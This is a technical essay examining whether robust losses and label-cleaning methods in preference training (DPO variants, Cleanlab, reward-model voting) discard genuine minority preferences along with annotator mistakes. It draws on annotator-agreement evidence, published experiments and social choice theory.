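If tiredness shifts most annotators' labels in the same direction, it can increase agreement. The tired annotators' labels then form the majority, and a robust loss gives less weight to labels from the few who are well rested.

### What mislabel rates the evidence allows

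If annotators make errors independently, their rate of agreement sets an upper limit on their error rate. At an error rate of 40%, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04, and agreement is higher than that in every dataset discussed here. The limit is about 24% for MultiPref, 19% for HelpSteer2 and 31% for the least consistent comparison of Reddit summaries, which may involve a language model. The true error rate could exceed these limits if annotators make the same mistakes, for example by misreading the guideline in the same way, because shared mistakes don't reduce agreement.

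Agreement rates don't set a lower limit on the error rate, because genuine disagreement could explain all the differences between annotators. The 2.5% from the Goldman Sachs prompts is some evidence that the error rate is at least a few per cent, although rating the harm of a prompt is a different task from comparing two long responses, and probably an easier one.

The evidence therefore allows the rate of independent errors in the two preference datasets to be anywhere from a few per cent to about a fifth or a quarter. That range is too wide to settle how much of the dissent is genuine. Among the populations compared in the previous section, raising the slip rate from 5% to 16% cut the share of dissenting labels that reflected real preferences from 83% to 36%. The top of the range is the least plausible, since it requires that careful readers never disagree about how long an answer should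 be, how to format it or when to refuse.

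## What robust losses and data cleaning remove in practice

Robust losses and cleaning tools have to discount or delete labels without knowing how common mislabels are. Some researchers who build these tools have examined which labels they discount or delete, and one team says openly that its method for image generators targets minority tastes as well as mistakes.

### Discounting minority tastes on purpose

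Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, fine-tuned image generators on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 959,000 image pairs in which a person chose the better image. They call a label that departs from the consensus a minority sample. Some of these labels are errors by lazy or confused annotators. Others are "subjective divergences", which they describe as valid but niche preferences that can come from personal taste or culture. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the weight of both.

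One example is a pair of fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. When 25 people of different ages and genders were asked which was better, 18 chose the left image and 7 the right. With so few people, the true share for the left image could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The dataset's only label for this pair favours the right image, so when the method discounts that label, it discounts the only record of what the 7 prefer.

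The method decides which labels to discount with a score made of two parts, "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability". Despite the names, neither part uses any information about annotators. The "annotators" are versions of the model itself, namely the one in training and averaged copies of its earlier states. Write l for the margin divided by β. The two parts are

c = 1 − the average of σ(15·l) over the versions,

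v = the variance of l over the versions.

Each label has a score u = v·c and a weight 1/(1 + k·u), where k is 10 for the smaller of the two image models and 1 for the larger. The method also requires a larger margin for labels with a low score, which further increases the influence of the majority's labels.

Suppose two versions of the model give a label the values l = 0.2 and l = 0.6. The variance is 0.08 and c is about 0.02, so at k = 10 the weight is 0.98. If the annotator had chosen the other image, both values of l would be negative. The variance would still be 0.08, but c would be about 0.98 and the weight 0.56. A label and its opposite always have the same variance, so only c, which depends on the margins, determines which gets the smaller weight. The weight is therefore the same whether the annotator chose an image by mistake or preferred it after careful thought.

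Because c never exceeds 1, the score can't exceed the variance, although Zhang and colleagues expect it to be high if either c or the variance is high. A label that every version of the model rejects equally strongly has zero variance and keeps its full weight. The discount therefore mainly affects dissenting labels on which the model's predictions are still changing, and it should shrink as training settles.

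Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random to measure the harm that minority samples do. They scored the results with ImageReward, which automatically predicts how much people will like an image. Ordinary DPO raised the smaller model's score from −0.15 to 0.16, but flipping 20% of the labels cut that gain by about half, leaving the score at 0.00. With Adaptive-DPO, the score was 0.34 at the same flip rate and 0.43 with no added flips.

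These flips represent minority preferences poorly. Zhang and colleagues admit that random flips are spread evenly, while real minority samples may depend on factors such as how hard a pair is to judge. Random flipping also reverses minority labels already in the data. If 10% of labels are minority samples, flipping 20% of all labels raises their share to 26%, but turns a fifth of the original minority labels into majority labels.

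The improvement without added flips is more relevant, and Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that minority samples harm training on real data. Another of their results weakens this inference. When they trained the smaller model simply to imitate the chosen images, it scored 0.31, almost twice DPO's score. That training gives full weight to every image that a minority chose, so minority labels can't be the whole reason why DPO did badly. (On the larger model, imitation did worse than DPO.)

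Zhang and colleagues also compared Adaptive-DPO with the simpler remedy of taking a majority vote among five labels per pair. Four of the five votes came from automatic scorers, so the person who had labelled the pair could easily be outvoted. The same four scorers then graded the trained models. The method scored 0.32, and the comparison used no new human labels. They considered having people relabel part of the dataset, but rejected this as expensive and likely to add new bias.

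The problem does not seem to be specific to images. *Diverging Preferences* found that length was the most common source of disagreement in the two text datasets it studied. This weighs against Zhang and colleagues' argument that noisy text labels are mostly errors because the criteria for text, such as length or accuracy, are relatively simple.

### What filters flag in real text data

Researchers looking for mislabels in text usually use Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH). Fujisawa and colleagues used Phi-2, a small language model, to estimate contamination in HH and two other datasets. Their estimate was highest for HH, at the 25% mentioned earlier. They then removed the flagged labels and trained several models on the rest. The win rate improved for every loss they tried, and DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

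Many of the removed examples began with a harmful or unethical request that an assistant should refuse, and both responses provided information anyway. It is hard to see what a correct label would be for such a pair. One annotator might choose the vaguer response because it does less harm, and another might choose the fuller one because it answers the question. Careful annotators disagree over refusals in other datasets, so they may well disagree over these pairs too.

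Developers have a good reason to remove such pairs, since they don't want the model to imitate either response. But that reason applies whichever response the annotator chose. If the win rate rose because the model saw fewer harmful responses, the improvement is little evidence about whether the removed labels were wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues report no new annotators in their main text, so their inspection can't show how many of the original annotators would have changed their minds.

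They also suggest using detected mislabels to evaluate annotators and encourage better feedback. In the earlier example with a 20% minority and a 5% slip rate, a filter that flagged all dissenting labels would flag 5% of a typical majority member's labels and 95% of a typical minority member's. A company that paid or kept annotators on this basis would soon have few left who prefer long responses, and its later datasets would show less disagreement.

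Pan and colleagues found that Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH samples, compared with 3.58% of samples in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF. They describe the flagged samples as *potentially* noisy and report no relabelling in their main text.

Part of the gap between HH and these other datasets may come from how the data was prepared. The framework defines a sample as a prompt with a single response, so each HH pair presumably became two samples, one good and one bad. A mediocre response is then labeled "good" or "bad" depending on whether the response it was paired with was worse or better. Such labels would be hard to predict even if all annotators agreed and made no mistakes. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings of individual responses, which avoids the problem.

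Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much of the data their method, SelectiveRM, should leave unmatched. On HH, that rule would exclude 39% of the samples.

### What happens when flagged labels are reversed

If most of the flagged labels were mistakes, reversing them should improve training. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this in *Clean First, Align Later* while comparing 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Their most successful method treats a label as unreliable if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A stricter version requires all six to do so. Yeh and Li either removed or reversed the unreliable labels, trained Llama3-8B on the resulting data with DPO, and scored the trained model's responses with a separate reward model.

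| Treatment of the data | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse those labels | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

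Reversing a group of labels increases the number of correct ones only if more than half of the group was wrong. On HH, reversing the labels that most models rejected raised the score from 6.00 to 7.01, as would be expected if most of them were wrong. Doing the same on PKU-SafeRLHF cut the score by about half, and on HelpSteer2 it lowered the score by about one point. This evidence is indirect, since a reward model's score doesn't necessarily rise steadily with the number of correct labels, but it is hard to reconcile with most of the rejected labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 being backwards.

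Yeh and Li read 50 flagged examples from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so reversing them did damage. People may have no real preference between two replies to a greeting, and may read a vague question in different ways. These examples look more like indifference and contested pairs than errors.

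Removing only the labels that all six models rejected lowered the score on three of the four datasets, while removing the larger group that contains them raised it on all four. This result is harder to explain, because labels that every model rejected should be the most obvious mislabels. Either those labels were more useful than they looked or the scores vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

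The last row of the table is perhaps the most informative, because that method doesn't use the labels. It uses a language model to tag the requests in each prompt and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. On HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, it improved the score more than removing the labels that GPT-4o judged to be wrong. Deleting labels without regard to which response they favour can therefore improve the score, so an improvement after cleaning isn't evidence that the deleted labels were mistakes.

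On evenly matched pairs, a vote among reward models is nearly random. If each of the six models picked a response at random, at least four would reject the label 34% of the time. The filter would therefore delete about a third of these labels, whatever the annotators' reasons for giving them.

Yeh and Li say they can't measure how often a cleaning method wrongly flags a label, because nobody has the correct labels. They used human annotators only to compare the trained models' responses on 50 prompts and check whether GPT-4o judged them the same way. As future work, they propose a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

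### Why standard tests miss a lost minority

Most evaluations of robust losses use labels that the researchers flipped themselves. Because the researchers know which labels are wrong, they can count how many a method finds and measure how well it resists them. But a flipped label doesn't represent any annotator's view. If the original labels were nearly unanimous, a method that deletes every dissenting label does well on such a test, and its score doesn't depend on whether its users include a minority.

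Some of the labels that nobody flipped may reflect real minority preferences, but accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show what happens to them, because it measures only whether the model favours the response the annotator chose. If people split 70/30 on the loan pair, a model that gives the short response a probability of 0.70 and one that gives it 0.99 both agree with 70% of the annotators. The average DPO loss on held-out labels would show that the second model is overconfident, since it is 0.61 for the first model and 1.39 for the second.

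When no correct answers are available, researchers usually have another model compare the responses. Fujisawa and colleagues used GPT-4, Yeh and Li used GPT-4o and a reward model, and Pan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge safety. These judges tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, an LLM judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs with diverging preferences and 73.1% of those with high agreement, so its verdicts alone would give little sign that people disagreed more about the first group.

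Using human judges wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose one model gives long responses to 30 of 100 questions about family loans and short responses to the rest, while a second model always gives short responses. If 70% of users prefer short responses and a random user judges each question, the second model wins 21 of the 30 comparisons where the models differ and loses 9. The overall win rate favours the second model, even though it has stopped serving the minority who prefer long responses. A researcher would have to report that group's results separately to see the problem.

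Yeh and Li's win rate is also easy to misread because it counts ties as wins. If the judge declared ties on a quarter of the prompts, two equally good models would each score 62.5% against the other. On UltraFeedback, one cleaning method had a win rate of 68% even though the separate reward model scored its responses lower than those of the model trained without cleaning.

### Dissent that follows a pattern

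Unlike random flips, a preference for short responses follows a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested several losses on patterned flips. They trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on HH after flipping labels to favor shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO. Their method, GAPO, lost accuracy gradually and did best throughout.

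Dr. DPO doesn't always do badly with 20% label noise. When Cho and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in a different dataset, it did almost as well as GAPO on a standard instruction-following test and better than SimPO, a DPO variant with no protection against noise.

Randomly flipping 20% of labels leaves every kind of pair with most of its original labels. Flips that depend on length can be concentrated on one kind of pair, where most labels may then favor the short response. A loss that strengthens majority preferences would learn this reversed preference more firmly than DPO does, and might extend it to similar, unaltered pairs. This could explain the result for Dr. DPO, although Cho and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

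If the altered labels had come from people who like short responses, the test would count their preference as an error wherever it differed from the original label. GAPO's higher accuracy would then mean that it was better than the other methods at excluding from the trained model a consistent preference held by at least a fifth of annotators. Dr. DPO's lower accuracy would mean that it had learned too much from those people. A developer who wants to limit the effect of annotators misreading a guideline would choose GAPO, but one who wants to serve people with different tastes might not.

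It is uncertain how GAPO would treat a real minority, because the weight it gives a label doesn't depend on the margin alone. For each batch of pairs, it makes a copy of the model and slightly changes the copy's parameters in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest. It then gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall a lot in the copy. Reversing a pair's label would turn that fall into an equal rise, so a dissenting label on an otherwise typical pair should get more weight than a label that agrees with the majority. But Cho and colleagues found that the pairs with the least weight included a disproportionate share of the altered ones. Something else about those pairs must have lowered their weight, such as how strongly they influence the model's parameters.

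### Keeping the labels that a filter would remove

A direct test would be to train the same model with an ordinary loss and with a robust one, then compare how well each version predicts the choices of different groups of annotators. None of the experiments on robust losses described so far reports this comparison. The closest evidence comes from a method designed for the opposite purpose to robust losses.

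In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues set out to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They used PRISM scores and left out annotators from the United States and the United Kingdom because they considered those countries' views the majority. Their method, SCPO, starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data.

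SCPO first discards every pair on which the global model agrees with the annotator, which leaves a half or a third of the data. A filter designed to find mislabeled pairs would delete the pairs that SCPO keeps. Oh and colleagues keep them because they may show what is distinctive about a country.

However, SCPO then gives less weight to the labels that the global model finds most improbable. When the global model gives the annotator's choice a probability p below one half, the label's weight at the simplest setting is p/(1 − p). A label with p = 0.4 has a weight of 0.67, and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. Oh and colleagues argue that the more strongly a label contradicts the global model, the less likely it is to reflect a genuine cultural preference. This assumption resembles the one behind Hölder-DPO, and it fails wherever a country's people firmly hold a view that the global model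 has learned to rate as improbable.

Oh and colleagues tested the filter and the weights separately and together. The next table gives the average accuracy across the seven countries, with OpenAssistant's reward model as the global model. They report accuracy on all test pairs and on country-specific pairs, which appear to be the ones that the global model gets wrong. If so, accuracy on the remaining pairs can be calculated from those two figures and the global model's accuracy of 58.6%.

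| Training | All pairs | Country-specific pairs | Other pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

The first two rows are the most relevant comparison for robust losses, because the weights, like a robust loss, discount labels that look improbable. The weights lowered overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but they lowered accuracy on country-specific pairs by a third, from 27.4% to 18.2%. Accuracy on these pairs fell in all seven countries. In South Africa, it fell from 25.7% to 17.8% while overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 64.8%, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the weights had improved the model for South Africans.

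The filter on its own had the opposite effect, but its 63% score on the country-specific pairs overstates what the model learned about each country. A model that reversed every judgement of the global model would score 100% on those pairs without having learned anything about the country. The filtered model contradicted the global model on 63% of the pairs where the annotators did so too, and on about 65% of the pairs where they didn't, so its disagreements with the global model didn't follow the annotators'. After ordinary fine-tuning, the corresponding rates were 27% and 13%, so that model had learned some of what the annotators in each country preferred. Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score on the country-specific pairs may be a sign of bias.

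Combining the filter and weights avoided both extremes, slightly improving on the overall accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and raising accuracy on country-specific pairs to 40.6%. Overall accuracy rose most in Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7%. The tuned version had the highest overall accuracy but lost nearly all of the gain on country-specific pairs.

The drop from 27.4% to 18.2% has two main weaknesses as evidence about robust losses. First, SCPO takes its weights from a fixed model. A robust loss recalculates its weights as the model learns, so it could restore weight to a minority's labels once the model begins to fit them. Second, the country-specific pairs certainly include some mistakes and arbitrary choices, since people who scored similar items twice in PRISM were often inconsistent. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be accuracy at predicting noise. Measuring how much would require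 asking the annotators again about the pairs on which they contradicted the global model.

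## When the majority is the right target

Losing a minority preference is a fault only if the model should have kept it. In their broader impact statement for Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues say they assume that the majority opinion in the training data is the true target and that minority opinions departing from it are noise to filter out, which they call a utilitarian perspective. They consider this assumption often reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, because most people tend to share the relevant standard. They say that disregarding minority voices is inappropriate and potentially harmful in opinion formation and deliberative dialogue, and they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

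This statement is candid but hard to act on. People bring all of these tasks to the same assistant, and one preference dataset often covers several of them. A developer who applies a single loss to the whole dataset makes the same assumption about the tax rule, the refusals and answer length.

### Counting people and adding up welfare

"Majoritarian" would describe Hölder-DPO's target more accurately than "utilitarian". Utilitarians favour whichever choice produces the most total welfare, so they consider how much each person gains or loses, while majority rule counts only how many people are on each side. The two favour different choices in the example of the college-admissions chatbot that learns to mention the Pell Grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of its users might come from high-income families. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers the welfare of each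 of those users by 1 unit and raises that of each other user by 10 units. Mentioning it then adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average, although 80% of users would vote against it.

The two standards agree if everyone cares equally about the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove something similar for ordinary preference training. They show that if hidden context adds an independent random amount to the utility of each response, always from the same distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. That condition may fit passing moods, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, because family income affects the value of information about the grant far more than the value of the other information.

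Giving more weight to people who care more also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and preference labels don't usually record how much anyone cares. Majority rule at least gives nobody extra influence for feeling strongly or claiming to.

### The choice of loss as a choice of voting rule

On a single pair, DPO and the robust losses rank the same response first and differ only in how confident they make the model. With three or more responses, they can rank different responses first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one from the set. At the minimum of the loss, each response's total predicted wins must equal its total wins in the data (apart from a small correction for regularisation),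 so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. The result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any response any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Borda count picks red. But a majority ranks blue first, so blue beats each of the other colours by 3 votes to 2.

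The next table gives the probabilities that a model with one free score per colour would learn from these people.

| Comparison | People who agree | Logistic loss (as in DPO) | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is better than green | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Blue is better than green | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| Red is better than blue | 40% | 58% | 0% |

No three scores reproduce all three shares, so minimizing the logistic loss gives a compromise that ranks red above blue. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the model predicts the majority choice with certainty on every pair, and the order blue, red, green matches all three majorities. Hölder-DPO's default loss is also symmetric, so it leads to the same order. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) uses the sigmoid loss, with an adjustable scale, as a smooth version of Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts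 the fewest individual choices.

Training moves towards the majority's order gradually. If all three scores start equal, every label has the same weight, and red's score rises fastest because red has the most wins. Blue overtakes it later, so a developer who stops training early could end up with red ranked first.

Red has some merit, though *Jackpot!* presents it as a counterintuitive result. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Unlike pairwise majority rule, the Borda count gives some weight to those two people's dislike of blue.

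Ordinary training is sometimes further from utilitarianism than a loss that follows pairwise majorities. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, 6 compared with 2.8 for B, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But 90% of people prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, just above A's 0.57. A loss that followed pairwise majorities would therefore make the utilitarian choice, A, while DPO's would favor B.

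The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red's wins would fall from 7 to 4 and blue would come first. Their labels would be deliberately wrong, which is another argument for targeting the majority.

A developer who wants the majority's choice can still use a loss that learns more than that. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the share of people who prefer each response in each pair determines the Borda ranking, the pairwise majorities and the Copeland ranking, which counts how many contests a response wins and loses. Nobody can recover the shares from the majorities alone. Training a model of the shares first and applying a voting rule afterwards, perhaps a different one for each topic, would therefore be more flexible. The best counterargument is that labelling mistakes distort the shares, whereas random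 flips don't change the majority on a pair if their rate is below one half.

One published result seems to contradict the Borda theorem. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But if that means each pair gets only one label, the majority on a pair is just that evaluator's choice, which may differ from the population's majority.

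Both voting rules also assume a model that can score every response freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. With such rewards, the trained model can prefer the worse of two responses even when all the annotators agree on which is better. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem can persist with polynomials and small neural networks. They describe such a model's capacity as limited. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences between responses, have the most influence on how training uses that capacity, and the model may get a subtle comparison wrong even when nobody disputes it. The original theorem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states it, covers convex losses such as the logistic one. The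 sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO's default aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Fujisawa and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no method of combining preferences is best for every purpose. The theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Suppose that such a rule follows every unanimous preference, always produces a consistent ranking, and orders any two options without regard to what people think of a third. Arrow proved that the rule must copy one person's ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF.

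The Borda count fails the condition about third options. In a vote between red and blue, blue wins 3 to 2. When green is added, red comes first, even though green is nobody's favourite. So under DPO, the winner can depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

Pairwise majority rule meets that condition but may not produce a ranking. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so any reward model must contradict at least one. Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee for symmetric losses assumes true rewards that agree with every majority, which cannot exist when the majorities form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* reports a finding by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the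 number of annotators grows. Real preferences may have enough structure to make cycles rarer than that.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all voting rules are equally good, and it doesn't justify treating minority opinions as noise. It doesn't apply to a choice between two responses, where a simple majority vote satisfies all its conditions. It also assumes that a rule uses only rankings and produces one ranking for everybody, so it doesn't cover rules that measure how much people care, or a model that adapts to its user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls impossibility results of this kind "suggestive but not directly dispositive". The choice of rule can matter a great deal. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives a set of ballots for which three established voting rules pick three different winners.

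### An expert who disagrees about a fact

On a factual question, the majority's view can be evidence of the right answer. If annotators judge independently and each picks the accurate response 60% of the time, the majority of nine annotators is right 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, probably the best argument for a loss that follows the majority.

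Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, adding annotators makes the majority less likely to be right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 annotators is right only about 2% of the time. The nine people who didn't notice that the long response about the loan gets a tax rule wrong may well be more likely to be wrong than right, because they don't know the rule and a longer response can look more thorough.

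If the developer knew how reliable each annotator was, the best method would weight each vote by the log-odds that it is right. An accountant who is right 95% of the time would get a weight of 2.9, and a colleague who is right 60% of the time would get 0.4. She would outweigh seven such colleagues but not eight. If the colleagues were right only 55% of the time, she would outweigh all nine. A robust loss that receives only the labels can't weight votes by reliability, and if it discounts improbable labels, it discounts hers the most. A developer who knows nothing about the annotators should still side with the nine, since a lone dissenter is probably careless more often than expert.

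A wrong tax rule isn't among the reasonable answers that an Overton-pluralistic model should give, so this case doesn't really raise a concern about pluralism.

### A request that the model might refuse

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed. One response lists them, and the other refuses. The user might be cleaning a bathroom or planning to hurt a neighbour. The majority's choice is weak evidence of whether answering or refusing such questions does less harm, because annotators never find out what users do with the answers.

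The majority's preference is easier to defend as a fair compromise when a model's answers could harm other people. Users can't each choose their own policy, because anyone who wanted to hurt a neighbour would choose the permissive one. Everyone has to live with a common rule, and voting is a familiar way to set one.

Defenders of robust losses can also argue that some minority labels express harmful preferences, such as a liking for abuse, which a distributionally pluralistic model would reproduce. This is a good reason to exclude those preferences, but rarity is a poor test of harm. A loss that follows the majority suppresses a harmful preference only while it is rare and strengthens it once most annotators share it, whereas a written rule against abuse works in both cases.

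Counting votes also doesn't account for how bad the worst outcome is. If 70% of annotators find a list of chemicals useful and 30% think it could get someone killed, the smaller group may have the better argument.

The majority can also depend on what the developer asked annotators to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, after using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it so that the prompts no longer revealed which instruction applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. A majority in the combined data would therefore depend partly on how many labels the developer collected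 under each instruction.

In the same experiment, a distributional reward model did better when Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted scores. It scored the harmful response higher only 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This method counts disagreement about a response against it. A loss that treated every majority preference as certain would leave little disagreement for the method to use.

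Overton pluralism matters most here. A model can present several views on a contested request, but only within limits that somebody sets. The majority's opinion could help set those limits, along with evidence about how much harm each answer is likely to do.

### A norm of politeness

Suppose a user wants to turn down a dinner invitation from an older colleague. One draft declines in a single plain sentence, and the other apologises at length and only hints at a refusal. In country A, 80% of people prefer the plain draft, compared with 10% in country B.

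Within each country, the majority's preference is good evidence of what is polite, because politeness depends largely on what people there expect. Across both countries combined, the majority's preference is neither evidence of correctness nor a fair compromise. If the model always wrote the plain draft, people in country B would offend their colleagues, while people in country A would give up almost nothing.

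The combined majority also depends on whom the developer hires. If 75% of the annotators come from country A, 62.5% of labels favour the plain draft. But if only 30% of the users live there, just 31% of users prefer the plain draft. Hölder-DPO at its default setting would still train the model to favour that draft with certainty, while DPO would train the model to favour it with less confidence.

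A developer who knew the annotators' countries could reweight the labels to match the users. Both losses would then favour the indirect draft, and users in country A would instead get the draft that suits them less. Steerable pluralism is a better solution because the model can write the draft that suits each user. The majority is then the right target only within each country, and training has to preserve the smaller group's labels.

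### A taste for long answers

No fact settles whether answers should be long, so the majority's taste is evidence only of what most people like. Still, it is a compromise that is difficult to improve on when the model knows nothing about the user. If 70% of users prefer short answers, a model that always writes short ones satisfies 70% of them. A distributionally pluralistic model would write long answers 30% of the time and satisfy only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

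Majority rule can even favour moderation. Suppose answers can have many possible lengths, and each person likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal in either direction. The median person's ideal length then beats every other length in a majority vote, and majority preferences can't form a cycle.

The compromise is less fair than it looks, however, because the same people lose every time. Those who lose a vote in a club or a parliament may win the next one, but the 30% who like long answers would get short ones to every question. They would also lose needlessly, since a long answer for Ben doesn't affect Ana. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also discusses a theorem of Amartya Sen's, which shows that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting individuals decide some matters for themselves. The length of an answer that only one person reads is clearly a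 matter to leave to that person. Steerable pluralism is easy to provide here because the user can change a setting or ask for more detail, so the majority's taste needs to decide only the default.

A single model has to give some response when a user hasn't stated a preference, which is a good reason to default to the majority's, but not much of a reason to prefer a robust loss. When annotators split 70/30 on a pair of responses and β = 0.1, a model trained with DPO already writes the majority's response almost every time. If few of the labels are mistakes, a robust loss would hardly change how often it does so, and the developer would lose the estimate of how many people preferred the other response.

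## How to tell mislabels from genuine disagreement

Anonymous labels can't show whether a dissenting annotator made a mistake, but a second answer from the same person, a written reason or a record of who gave each label often can. These kinds of evidence cost different amounts, and each misses some mistakes. Two of the earlier populations are useful for comparing them because they produce identical anonymous labels. The divided population has a 20% minority that prefers long responses and a 5% slip rate, while the careless one has no minority and a 23% slip rate.

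### Asking the same person again

Suppose every annotator labels the same pair again a few weeks later, and slips are independent. An annotator gives the same answer twice by slipping both times or neither time. In the divided population, where annotators slip 5% of the time, this happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. In the careless population, where they slip 23% of the time, the probability is 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%. About 50 repeated labels would usually be enough to tell which population produced the data.

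If everyone has a definite preference and the same slip rate e, the share a of repeated answers gives that rate directly:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This gives a slip rate of 5% for the divided population and 23% for the careless one. The slip rate and the overall 77% share for short responses then determine the size of the minority. Intermediate cases need more data. With a 10% minority and a 16% slip rate, 100 repeated labels would narrow the slip rate only to between about 10% and 23%.

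Asking annotators the same question again also helps identify which individual labels are slips, which the slip rate alone cannot do. In the divided population, each dissenting label initially has a 17% chance of being a slip. That chance falls to 1% if the annotator confirms the label and rises to 80% if the annotator reverses it.

Annotators with no preference make the formula's estimates wrong. If 54% of people prefer short responses and the rest pick at random, people repeat their answers 77% of the time, and the formula gives a 13% slip rate and a 13% minority, even though nobody slips and nobody prefers long responses. Asking everyone a third time would reveal the error, because 5.8% of these people would choose the long response all three times, compared with the 8.9% that the formula implies. Detecting a difference this small takes several hundred people, so it is easier to add a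 "no preference" button to the form.

Developers can get similar evidence without showing anyone the same pair twice if each person labels several pairs of the same kind. In the divided population, an annotator picks the long response in both of two different pairs 18.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% in the careless one. The second figure would be higher if some people were more careless than others. But if nobody prefers long responses and nobody errs more than half of the time, it can't exceed 0.23 × 0.5, or 11.5%. A rate of 18.3% therefore shows that some people consistently choose long responses, for whatever reason.

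The reason may be a mistake. If a fifth of the annotators had misread the guideline as asking for completeness, they would produce the same 90.5% and 18.3%. Repeated labels also overstate consistency when people remember their first answer, so the interval between labels should be long and the two responses should swap places the second time.

### Asking for reasons

If an annotator explains a choice by writing "it covers more ground", a colleague can see that the annotator was judging completeness when the guideline asked what would help a hurried reader. Annotators who have to write a reason should also catch many of their own wrong clicks, since it is hard to explain a choice they didn't mean to make.

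The VariErr procedure from Weber-Genzel and colleagues is labour-intensive because annotators later judge one another's reasons as well as their own. Four annotators and 500 items produce about 2,000 reasons, and having all four judge each one takes about 8,000 further judgements. A developer who only wanted to know whether annotators stood by their own labels could have them judge only their own reasons, which would take about 2,000 judgements.

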